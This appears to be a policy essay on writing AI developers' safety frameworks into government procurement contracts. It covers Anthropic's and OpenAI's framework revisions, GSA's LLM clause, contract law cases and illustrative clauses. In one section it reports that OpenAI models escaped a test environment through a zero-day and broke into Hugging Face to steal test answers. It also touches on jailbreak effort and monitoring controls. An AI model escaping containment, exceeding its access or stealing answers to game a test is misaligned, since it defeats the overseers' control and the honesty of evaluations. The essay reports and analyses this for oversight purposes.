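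Anthropic had an honest reason for the July change. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and AI that only keeps progress from slowing may not qualify. The company also still declared the threshold met under the looser wording. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced this in an amended stock prospectus on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. For the period up to 15 July, METR had used figures in a private Risk Report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling. When results are that close, small changes in wording can decide whether a duty applies.

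The May change to the weapons threshold raised the level of ability required but lowered the level of harm. Version 3.1 covered a model that could "significantly help" a team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The newer text covers a model that can replace scarce, world-leading experts, and the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A contracting officer could not tell whether the developer's duty had become stronger or weaker.

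Developers can also do more than their frameworks require. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Version 3.1 of its policy had confirmed that the company could do this. A customer relying on the same text could not have demanded the pause unless one of the policy's narrow commitments to delay applied.

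### Repairs and their costs

An agency that incorporates the framework "as amended from time to time" accepts every later revision in advance. If the developer can remove a duty whenever it likes, its promise to perform that duty is close to the illusory promises in *Ridge Runner*. The agency can limit this power by adding a few sentences to the contract, such as the examples below.

> (1) The contractor shall comply with the passages of its framework (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) listed in Attachment J. A complete, unredacted copy of the framework is Attachment K and forms part of this contract. (2) If terms conflict, the government's safety schedule prevails over Attachment K, and Attachment K prevails over any license agreement or terms of service. (3) At least 30 days before a change to the framework takes effect, the contractor shall deliver the new text and a copy marked to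 show every change. The contractor shall notify the contracting officer within 5 business days of deciding that a model or its rate of progress has met a threshold in the framework. (4) A change to a listed passage applies to this contract only when the contracting officer accepts it in writing. The contractor may always take safety measures beyond those the listed passages require. (5) If a listed passage has more than one reasonable meaning, the one that requires more of the contractor applies. The contractor's own interpretation does not bind the government.

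Fixing the version of the framework in the contract gives the contracting officer a stable text, but agencies lose some of the convenience of sharing one. Agencies that awarded contracts in the middle of March, April, May, June and July 2026 would each have had a different version of Anthropic's policy. The March contract would also have lacked the Trust's new power to request outside reviews, unless the contracting officer accepted the later text.

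Locking a developer's safety policy into a contract still leaves the documents it relies on free to change. Anthropic keeps its detailed safety goals in a separate roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how it removed one goal in October after completing it early, which was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the efforts of everyone in its bug bounty program. An agency that wanted Anthropic to maintain that ability would need to write that duty into the contract. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. A contract awarded in December would not automatically include it.

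Requiring advance notice and marked copies of revisions should be the least burdensome fix. Anthropic already publishes marked copies of versions 3.1 to 3.4 of its policy, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report. The policy requires publication only by the day a revision takes effect, so 30 days' notice would be a new burden. The agency would also have to pay someone to read the changes. Marked copies are less useful for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, so the agency could then ask for a table showing where each old duty went.

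The second sentence of paragraph 3 covers events like the one in November. Zinner found no separate announcement of Anthropic's determination in its newsroom or on its policy page. An official who watched only those pages would not have known the threshold had been met.

Requiring consent protects the agency from weaker terms, but someone has to decide which terms are weaker. That can be hard, as the May weapons threshold shows, so paragraph 4 covers every change to a listed passage. The General Services Administration set a precedent in software buying with a clause it adopted in 2018. Under that clause, a vendor may make minor changes to its license terms on its own, but material changes need a contract modification that both sides sign.

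Requiring an agency's consent to changes can cause problems when the passage governs the whole company. In July, Anthropic restricted access to its unredacted Risk Reports, partly because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. An agency with the May version in its contract could insist that Anthropic keep circulating the reports to all staff with regular clearance, which might make the information less secure. Attachment J should therefore focus on passages that affect the model the agency uses or the information it receives. For other passages, the agency could accept notice of changes and a right to stop ordering.

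An interpretation rule addresses the discretion that a framework can give its developer. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, its Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the contract incorporates that sentence without a limit, Anthropic can argue that its own employee decides what the duty means. Readings of a framework can differ sharply, as they did in the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

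Courts ordinarily read unclear terms against their author, which might help the government because the developer wrote the framework. But the developer could reply that the agency chose the passages and wrote the clause that made them binding. Paragraph 5 avoids that argument. Bidders will charge for the added risk or ask the agency to drop passages they consider vague. The agency can reduce the cost by sending written questions about unclear passages before award and attaching the answers to the contract.

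None of these fixes prevents a developer from publishing a vaguer framework before bidding on the next contract. A company that expects customers to enforce every firm promise has a reason to make fewer of them, and a bidder with a less detailed framework takes on lighter duties than its rivals. An agency can counter this by scoring frameworks when it compares bids, or by setting a minimum that every framework must meet. Both options require the agency to judge which safety duties matter, which is some of the expert work it hoped to avoid.

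## The case for duties of effort with reporting and testing rights

An agency can pay for good safety work even if it cannot define it in advance. Under this kind of contract, the developer promises reasonable efforts to keep the model safe, reports regularly on what it tried and what failed, and lets the government test the model and stop using it. The contract fixes the reporting dates and the government's access, and the developer chooses the tests and safeguards. This takes much less expert drafting than a schedule of deliverables, and it doesn't tie either side to a test that may soon be useless. The drawback is that a contracting officer who thinks the developer did too little has to prove it, mostly from the developer's own records.

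### Karnofsky's case against hard requirements

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 papers set out tripwires and limit evals, has since made the most detailed argument for a looser approach. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that became version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post published on the day of the release, he argues that a rigid promise based on correct predictions makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, but one based on bad predictions gets in the way of doing the right thing. He adds that staff who think a rule is unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

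Karnofsky says that one requirement in Anthropic's earlier policy, to resist jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses, worked fairly well. Engineers had to build filters into production systems and keep their running costs low, while other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked. These people worked in different departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes they would not have achieved the same result without a public goal that leadership supported.

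The security requirement had mixed results. It pushed staff to focus on preventing theft of the model, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorized access to the model. That confusion is a reason to write requirements more clearly, whether or not they are rigid.

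Karnofsky thinks the requirements for more capable future models did harm. People generally took them to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its models against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development or slowing it almost to a halt. Staff could spend heavily on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that models reached the threshold late.

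The same requirements put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because the company might have to stop work while its competitors continued if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Such pressure is more dangerous when results are unclear, and Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold had come to depend on more subjective assessments than it liked.

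Version 3.0 therefore relies more on public goals, which Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" and distinguishes from hard commitments. The company publicly grades its own progress, and its Risk Reports must discuss any goals it missed. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to keep staff working toward the goals. After Anthropic published an earlier report on its safeguards, colleagues often reminded people who proposed changes to a filter that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

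Karnofsky also expects more honest reports when a bad finding carries no automatic penalty. The same applies to contracts, because a developer that would lose revenue by finding its own model dangerous has a reason to avoid that finding. An agency can reduce the problem by having government testers decide whether a trigger has occurred.

Karnofsky's reliance on motivated staff is harder to apply to federal contracts. He concedes in his post that the text of the new policy does not force a company to write good reports, and that such policies work mostly through employees who take them seriously. Anthropic may have many such employees, but a contracting officer running an open competition cannot assume that the winner will, and has to write terms that also work for a bidder with little interest in safety.

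### The critics' answer

Version 3.0 drew angry responses from people who had treated the earlier policy as a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reports that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter compares the change to a website that promises never to share private messages, then edits its privacy policy and shares them.

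Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky maintains that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. But he also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding commitment. A government buyer should therefore put any assurance it relies on into the contract, because it can't enforce an employee's explanation of a policy, however confident.

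The same commenter had argued for years that no AI company could soon protect its models from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky largely agrees, and both consider the old security target unrealistic. But Karnofsky wants to replace it with goals that companies can reach, while the commenter has given up on if-then commitments and wants governments to restrict AI development directly.

They also disagree about whether the jailbreak work succeeded. The commenter estimated that about ten hours of work could get past the protections on basically any model, which would barely slow a serious weapon-maker. Another participant objected that the evidence concerned a chemical weapon, which was outside the scope of Anthropic's protections at the time. A researcher involved then explained that a later method had worked for biology after roughly 40 hours, and that Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Without an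 agreed measure of success, well-informed people could disagree about whether the same effort had achieved much, and a contracting officer would face the same difficulty.

GovAI's researchers came to view Anthropic's new policy fairly favorably, but GovAI still worries that the company is "grading its own homework". Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of highly capable models. Either promise would be simple to write into a contract and fairly easy to check.

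Outside review can correct some of the bias in self-reporting. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR, which had seen some non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The review did not establish that the risk was high, but it shows that a reviewer can publish an unwelcome result about a company that gave it access. A contract could require the developer to deliver an outside review with each report and to answer every criticism in writing.

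Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 gives Karnofsky's side some support, because it came nine months after the company dropped the implied promise to pause.

### The economics of vague and measured terms

Buyers and sellers often choose vague terms because exact wording costs money up front, while vague wording costs them only if a dispute arises. Suppose, for illustration, that exact safety terms take $200,000 of expert time and that a dispute over vague terms would cost $500,000 more than one over exact terms. The exact terms then save money only if the chance of a dispute is above 40% (200,000 / 500,000). If 20 agencies share the drafting cost, each pays $10,000 and the break-even chance falls to 2%. It is therefore worth spending far more to draft a text for the whole government than a clause for one purchase.

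Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, add another reason. They studied agreements to buy companies, which usually let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse" change. The parties often leave that phrase vague even though they can afford excellent lawyers. Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of litigating a vague term can be useful because it discourages the buyer from bringing a weak claim.

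This works less well for AI safety. A company with billions of dollars at stake will pay to litigate a strong claim, but an agency whose supplier neglected its safeguards may have suffered no visible loss, so the expense could deter it from pursuing even a strong claim.

Exact terms can also distort the work itself. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version with two tasks, the worker chooses the effort on each, *e*₁ and *e*₂, to make this as large as possible:

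> a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ − C(e₁ + e₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rewards for each unit of effort on the two tasks, and *C* is what the total effort costs the worker. If *a*₁ is larger than *a*₂, moving effort from the second task to the first raises the worker's pay without adding to the total effort, so the worker moves all of it. An employer who cannot measure the second task cannot reward it, so *a*₂ is zero and any bonus for the first task draws all the effort there. If the second task matters enough, and the worker would do some of both without a bonus, the employer does better to pay a flat wage.

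An AI developer's measured task might be to deliver a report by 1 March, while its unmeasured task is to search for dangers that nobody has listed. If the agency withholds money only for a late report, managers may move their best people from the search to the report. This risk is a good argument against long schedules of deliverables with large penalties.

The result assumes that the developer is willing to do useful safety work without a specific reward and that the two tasks compete for the same effort. Either assumption may be wrong. Karnofsky's experience suggests that doing one task sometimes helps with the other. Writing the safeguards report made staff gather information from across Anthropic and helped them better understand where the protections were weakest. An agency can reduce the distortion by ordering documents that good safety work produces anyway, such as complete test logs,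 rather than reports that staff would write only for the government.

### How courts read promises of effort

A promise of effort is enforceable, even though the promisor does not guarantee a result. In the Second Circuit's *Bloom v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1979), Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brand, agreeing to pay the seller a royalty on each barrel and to use its "best efforts" to promote the beer and keep sales high. Under a new controlling owner, Falstaff cut Ballantine's yearly advertising from $1 million to $115,000, and sales collapsed. The court found a breach. Falstaff could not ignore Ballantine's sales whenever that was better for its own profits, although it did not have to bankrupt itself to promote the beer.

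The court's approach to proof is useful for a safety duty. The seller did not have to identify the exact steps that Falstaff should have taken. Once the seller showed that Falstaff did not care about the volume of sales, Falstaff had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. An agency might similarly show that a developer dismissed its safety testers or ignored repeated warnings, then ask the developer to explain what it did instead.

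The seller in *Bloom* could see beer sales falling, but safety work is harder to measure. When a failure is hidden inside a company, the buyer needs access to the company to find it. A Delaware court dealt with such a case in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018). Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, a generic drug maker, and Akorn promised to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to run its business normally until the sale closed. Anonymous letters then alleged problems with Akorn's laboratory data.

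Fresenius used its contractual right of access to send in outside experts. The court found that Akorn had broken its promise, in part by cancelling regular audits and relying on fabricated data in a regulatory filing. Delaware's Supreme Court later upheld Fresenius's withdrawal on other grounds. Without the letters and the right of access, Fresenius might never have learned enough to sue. A safety clause therefore needs a right to see records and a safe way for the developer's employees to report problems to the agency.

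Drafters will probably gain little by choosing a stronger adjective for "efforts". Lawyers who negotiate company sales often rank "best efforts" above "reasonable efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts", but the *Akorn* court noted that past decisions give this ranking little support. Federal contracting officers may also know "best efforts" from the standard clause in contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, under which the supplier uses its best efforts to finish within the estimated cost and can generally stop when the money runs out.

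Federal judges could look to *Bloom* and *Akorn* in a government contract dispute, but neither decision would bind them. An agency can make the outcome more predictable by listing the minimum steps that count as reasonable effort, such as testing each new version and investigating every credible report of a jailbreak. As the list grows, the duty becomes more like a schedule of deliverables.

### GSA's clause on large language models

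The main federal example of combining duties of effort with reporting and testing in a contract is clause 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration wrote in 2026 for purchases of large language models (LLMs). Most of the clause concerns data, including restrictions on what vendors may do with the government's prompts and the model's answers. It does not require a safety framework, but an agency could adapt several of its terms to severe risks.

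GSA released the first draft of the clause on 6 March and a heavily revised one on 17 June. It then issued the final text as a class deviation, which let it use the clause before formal rulemaking. The final text took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it earlier and may add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts open to many agencies (Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

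The final text covers purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It excludes tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The table compares the three versions on the terms that are most relevant to safety or that vendors contested most.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Text effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
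| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for its AI provider's compliance | "Due diligence" over developers, operators, integrators and service providers | "Best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for US-controlled models, with criteria for foreign control | Some requirements do not extend to fully open models and open-source components |
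| 72-hour notice | Confirmed or suspected security incident | Security incident | Material violation of the clause |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breach of the Unbiased AI Principles | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

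#### Duties of effort

The duty on factual answers changed in substance as well as wording. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, required the contractor to make commercial efforts to ensure that the system was truthful, neutral and free of "ideological dogmas". The final text requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions and put accuracy first. An officer can look for evidence of design and training work in the developer's records, but could hardly establish that a model was free of dogma.

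The new sentence has its own drafting problem. As Will quotes it, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to do several things "and must acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information is incomplete. The second "must" could create an absolute duty, which the contractor would breach the first time its model gave an overconfident answer. GSA more likely meant acknowledging uncertainty to be another aim of the contractor's efforts. A court would probably choose the milder reading, since the government wrote the text.

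The duty to vet suppliers is easier to check. According to Wiley, the contractor must use best efforts to carry out due diligence when it selects and oversees subcontractors, and must be able to show that it complied through subcontractors' attestations and records of its checks. An officer can ask for those records, confirm that they exist, and send them to a specialist to judge the quality of the vetting. A safety clause could likewise require best efforts and evidence of compliance.

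#### Dated duties

The final text requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The contractor must also report within seven calendar days any "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes its answers worse or less truthful.

The seven-day notice is the closest GSA comes to a duty about severe risk. If a developer switched off a filter against hacking requests, the agency should hear about it within a week. But the company first has to decide that both the change and its effect were material. The deadline is easy to check, but an officer may be unable to show that the seven days ever began. A drafter could fix this by listing changes that always require notice, such as removing a filter or replacing the model.

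In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so a developer that rarely tested its updates would have had less to report. GSA required the notice to describe the change and its purpose, the method of evaluation, and any new limitations or harms. A safety clause should keep that list, because an agency cannot act on a notice that only announces "an update to our safeguards."

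GSA's March text also required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the agency access to a new model alongside the old one before retiring the old one, for 30 days if the new model was a major version and 15 if it was minor. This overlap would help a buyer concerned with safety because government testers could compare the two models before anyone depended on the new one. A firm duty would be better than a duty of effort here, since the developer controls when it retires a model.

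#### Government rights

The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Under the terms GSA set out in March, the contractor had to supply tools for running the government's own benchmarks on the system as government users received it, and the government did not have to reveal its questions. GSA also classed the benchmarks as government data, which the contractor could not use to improve a model. This would have prevented a developer from training its model to pass the test.

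Tests of the delivered system include the effect of any filters, so they reveal little about the danger from a stolen model. The testing right is of little use to an agency without testers, and the clause does not appear to set a failing score.

The right to suspend partly makes up for this. Under the June draft, the government could suspend use until the contractor had addressed performance problems, so the two sides could dispute whether a problem existed and whether the contractor had solved it. The final text lets the government suspend use "at any time", so an officer worried by a test result can suspend use without first proving a breach.

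Another of GSA's March terms could have worked against safety. It barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", which might include a filter on questions about dangerous viruses, and let the government use the system for any lawful purpose. The final clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies, according to Wiley, and a published safety framework is a vendor policy. An agency that wants the developer to keep its filters on or follow its published framework should list those protections in the contract and state that the GSA clause does not override them.

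### What vendors objected to and what changed

Vendors' strongest objections had little to do with severe risk. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) traces the June revision to industry's response to the March draft. GSA narrowed the clause's scope and dropped the flat ban on foreign AI. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) also lists protection for trade secrets and a requirement to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix a failure before termination for cause.

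Contractors thought the June draft was better but still wanted changes. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and the move to screening foreign ownership by risk. It asked for a phased start and objected to obligations that developers of open-weight models could not meet. These developers publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, so they may have no relationship with the contractor that uses the model. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticized the treatment of open-source AI and the Unbiased AI Principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

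Much of the argument was about which companies the duties should reach. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft required contractors to pass the requirements down the whole supply chain, including to developers that had no contract with the government. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews replied that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and contractors now have to pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

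That limit makes sense for a data clause, but it would leave a gap in a safety clause. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company may never see the government's prompts, yet it is often the only company that can test the model for dangerous abilities or retrain it. An agency that borrows GSA's text for a safety duty should place the duty on whoever controls the model and its safeguards.

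GSA made other concessions in the final text. It removed most of the wording about ideology. It also exempted fully open models and open-source components from the flow-down of the foreign-control terms, but not models with only their parameters published. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some earlier commenters were relieved by the result but still worried about how it would work in practice.

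GSA kept its right to test and widened its right to suspend, so vendors did not get everything they wanted. The vendors' comments are reasonable evidence that companies will accept short deadlines and government testing as conditions of sale. They are weaker evidence of what companies will accept on severe risks, because giving notice about data is a much smaller burden than promising to hold back a dangerous model.

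### Adapting the approach to severe risks

A safety clause could combine GSA's testing and suspension rights with Karnofsky's public goals. The text below is illustrative.

> (1) The contractor shall use reasonable efforts to prevent users of the model from obtaining help with the harms listed in Attachment G. Reasonable efforts include at least the steps in Attachment L.
>
> (2) Every three months, the contractor shall deliver a report of its safety goals for the period, the work done and staff hours spent on each, and every goal it missed or weakened, with reasons. An outside reviewer listed in Attachment E shall comment on the report in writing, and the contractor shall deliver the comments unedited.
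>
> (3) The contractor shall keep the records that support each report for three years and shall give the contracting officer access to them within 5 business days of a request.
>
> (4) The government may test the model at any time and need not disclose its prompts. The contractor shall not use the prompts or the answers to change a model or filter without the contracting officer's written permission.
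>
> (5) If the government obtains prohibited help in a test, or if the contractor cannot produce a record required by paragraph 3, the contractor shall have the burden of showing that it made reasonable efforts.
>
> (6) The contracting officer may suspend use of the model at any time without finding a breach.

Paragraph 5 borrows from *Bloom*. The developer holds the evidence of its own work, so it is fair to ask the developer to produce it. A single successful jailbreak does not prove neglect, and a developer with good records should be able to answer that charge. The word "prohibited" still needs scoring rules like those in Attachment H.

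The permission in paragraph 4 matters because a developer may need to see a successful attack to fix the weakness. The agency can release the prompt used in that attack and keep the other prompts secret for the next test.

Under paragraph 2, a developer could set itself easy goals and report every quarter that it had met them. Karnofsky expects comparison between companies to discourage this, and an agency with several suppliers can compare them itself. The agency could also ask bidders to propose their first year of goals and score those goals in the competition. The outside reviewer can point out if goals set after that are too easy, but the contracting officer cannot reject a report for lack of ambition unless the contract sets a minimum.

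## Whether exact wording has settled disputes over broken commitments

The case for checkable deliverables depends on the assumption that clear wording makes a breach easier to find. Since 2024, critics have accused several AI companies of breaking their own safety commitments, and these disputes are a rough test of that assumption. They are weak evidence about how a contract dispute would end, because none arose under a procurement contract, where a contracting officer would have had to accept or reject the developer's work. They are also a biased sample, because companies that keep clear promises rarely make the news.

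### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A table in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists risks in one column and safeguards in the next. For a model with High ability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for "large-scale internal deployment", or heavy use inside the company. It adds no other condition. The risk column, however, describes a model that gets around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

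A second table is also ambiguous. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High or Critical ability in any tracked category. This could apply to every such model, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. On the broader reading, OpenAI would also have had to produce this report for earlier GPT-5 models, which it treated as High for biology.

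On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI explains in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of High ability but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, and it concedes in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the duty applied, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it had not met it.

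In the card, OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred together with long-range autonomy.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which had required the company to follow its published framework since January. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson added that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove it, because an earlier and less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that it had no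 robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office in February, it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The critics' reading of the first table is better, because a reader would expect any condition on a safeguard to appear beside it. OpenAI can still argue for its reading, because the column heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", ties each safeguard to the risk next to it, and that risk involves both abilities. A court might give little weight to what OpenAI privately meant, but it would have to consider the heading.

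Eight more words would have settled which reading was right: "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy". OpenAI could have secured its own meaning just as briefly by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy". With that version, though, the parties would have argued about whether the model had an ability that OpenAI could not reliably test. A contract that includes the exception needs a named test and a rule for missing results, as in this illustrative clause:

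> The contractor shall deliver a misalignment safeguards report before more than 50 of its staff use a model that it rates High for cybersecurity. A precautionary rating counts as a High rating. The contractor need not deliver the report if a valid result on the autonomy test named in Attachment A is below the limit stated there.

The number replaces "large-scale", which OpenAI and its critics could also have disputed. The second sentence prevents a developer from arguing that nobody proved the model was High. A developer with no valid test result cannot use the exception.

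An agency could pay a skeptical outsider to look for such gaps in the text before it awards the contract. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and said it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. Finding the gaps takes less work than arguing about them after a release, although no reader will catch them all.

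### The July 2026 break-in and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. They reached the open internet through a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

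Critics asked whether the models had crossed the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to have crossed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion but accepted that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. In August OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it did not name the unreleased model.

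A model can meet the Critical definition by finding and exploiting zero-days across many systems, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack. The table shows how the definition's key phrases leave room for argument about the July attack, and how a contract could narrow them. The suggested wording is illustrative.

| Phrase in the threshold | Possible dispute about July | Narrower contract wording |
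|---|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" | Did the flaws include the most severe kinds, such as one giving control of an operating system? | At least one working exploit in each severity band of a named scoring system |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Were OpenAI's test environment and Hugging Face hardened and critical, and are two systems "many"? | Three or more systems from an attached list |
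| "novel strategies" | Is a new combination of familiar steps novel? | Any successful attack on a listed system, whether or not the method is new |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Does an instruction to solve a hacking test count, if the model chose its own target? | Any attack for which no person supplied the target's flaws or the steps |

Another part of the definition, "without human intervention", caused less difficulty because the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Their reported autonomy also weakened the defense OpenAI had made in February. Johnston pointed out that a model that could do this clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. On either reading of the April 2025 table, a High model with long-range autonomy needed those safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI could still have argued that a test was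 not large-scale deployment. OpenAI later reported that retrospective testing led it to believe the safeguards it then used in its public products would have prevented the attack.

The promised response is also loosely worded. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" standards, and the framework doesn't require any outsider to approve them, so the company could end the halt by writing a document. It is also unclear whether the duty begins when the company suspects a model is Critical or when it formally decides so.

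OpenAI faced that question with Astra, which had no part in the July attack. After its first warning on 7 August, it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI reported on 18 August that some Astra training and evaluations already met the requirements, while a significant number of other workloads were still paused. It restarted its large training run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

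If the halt rule applied from the first suspicion, OpenAI arguably should have stopped all work on Astra until it had specified the new standards. If the rule applied only from the formal rating, the company could reply that the standards already existed by then, so it had nothing to halt. A contracting officer with only the framework's text would have struggled to reject that reply. The partial pauses may have given the public most of the protection the rule's drafters wanted, but an officer could not have told from the framework which activities had to stop.

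In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting it when it rated Astra under the old definition. Anyone can see that this expectation was not met, but OpenAI broke no promise because it had only said it "expected" to make the update.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the framework as the company had described in February. It explains that Astra's cyber ability and its ability to act autonomously require safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, monitored all Astra work that involved tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

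On 18 November OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training environments with no internet connection and monitoring that stops the work automatically if a model gets online. For research workloads, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A technical representative could check that limit by timing a drill, but nobody could check a commitment to "halt further development" that way.

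The document OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53 has become less specific. Since May 2026, OpenAI has used the Frontier Governance Framework, which repeats the Critical cyber definition as its highest tier but omits the duty to halt development and the rule that High cyber ability requires misalignment safeguards. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable. California would therefore have had less specific text to enforce after the July attack than in February, although OpenAI states that the two frameworks together describe its practices.

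The new document sets deadlines for some duties. OpenAI must assess the framework at least every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models.

Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, criticizes it for defining risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI and so is a party to the wider dispute. Two companies are too few to show that enforcement makes developers write vaguer promises, and both may have wanted to keep ambitious internal goals separate from legal minimums. Whatever their reasons, an agency that relies on the compliance document would get the weaker text.

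### Missed dates and a numeric limit

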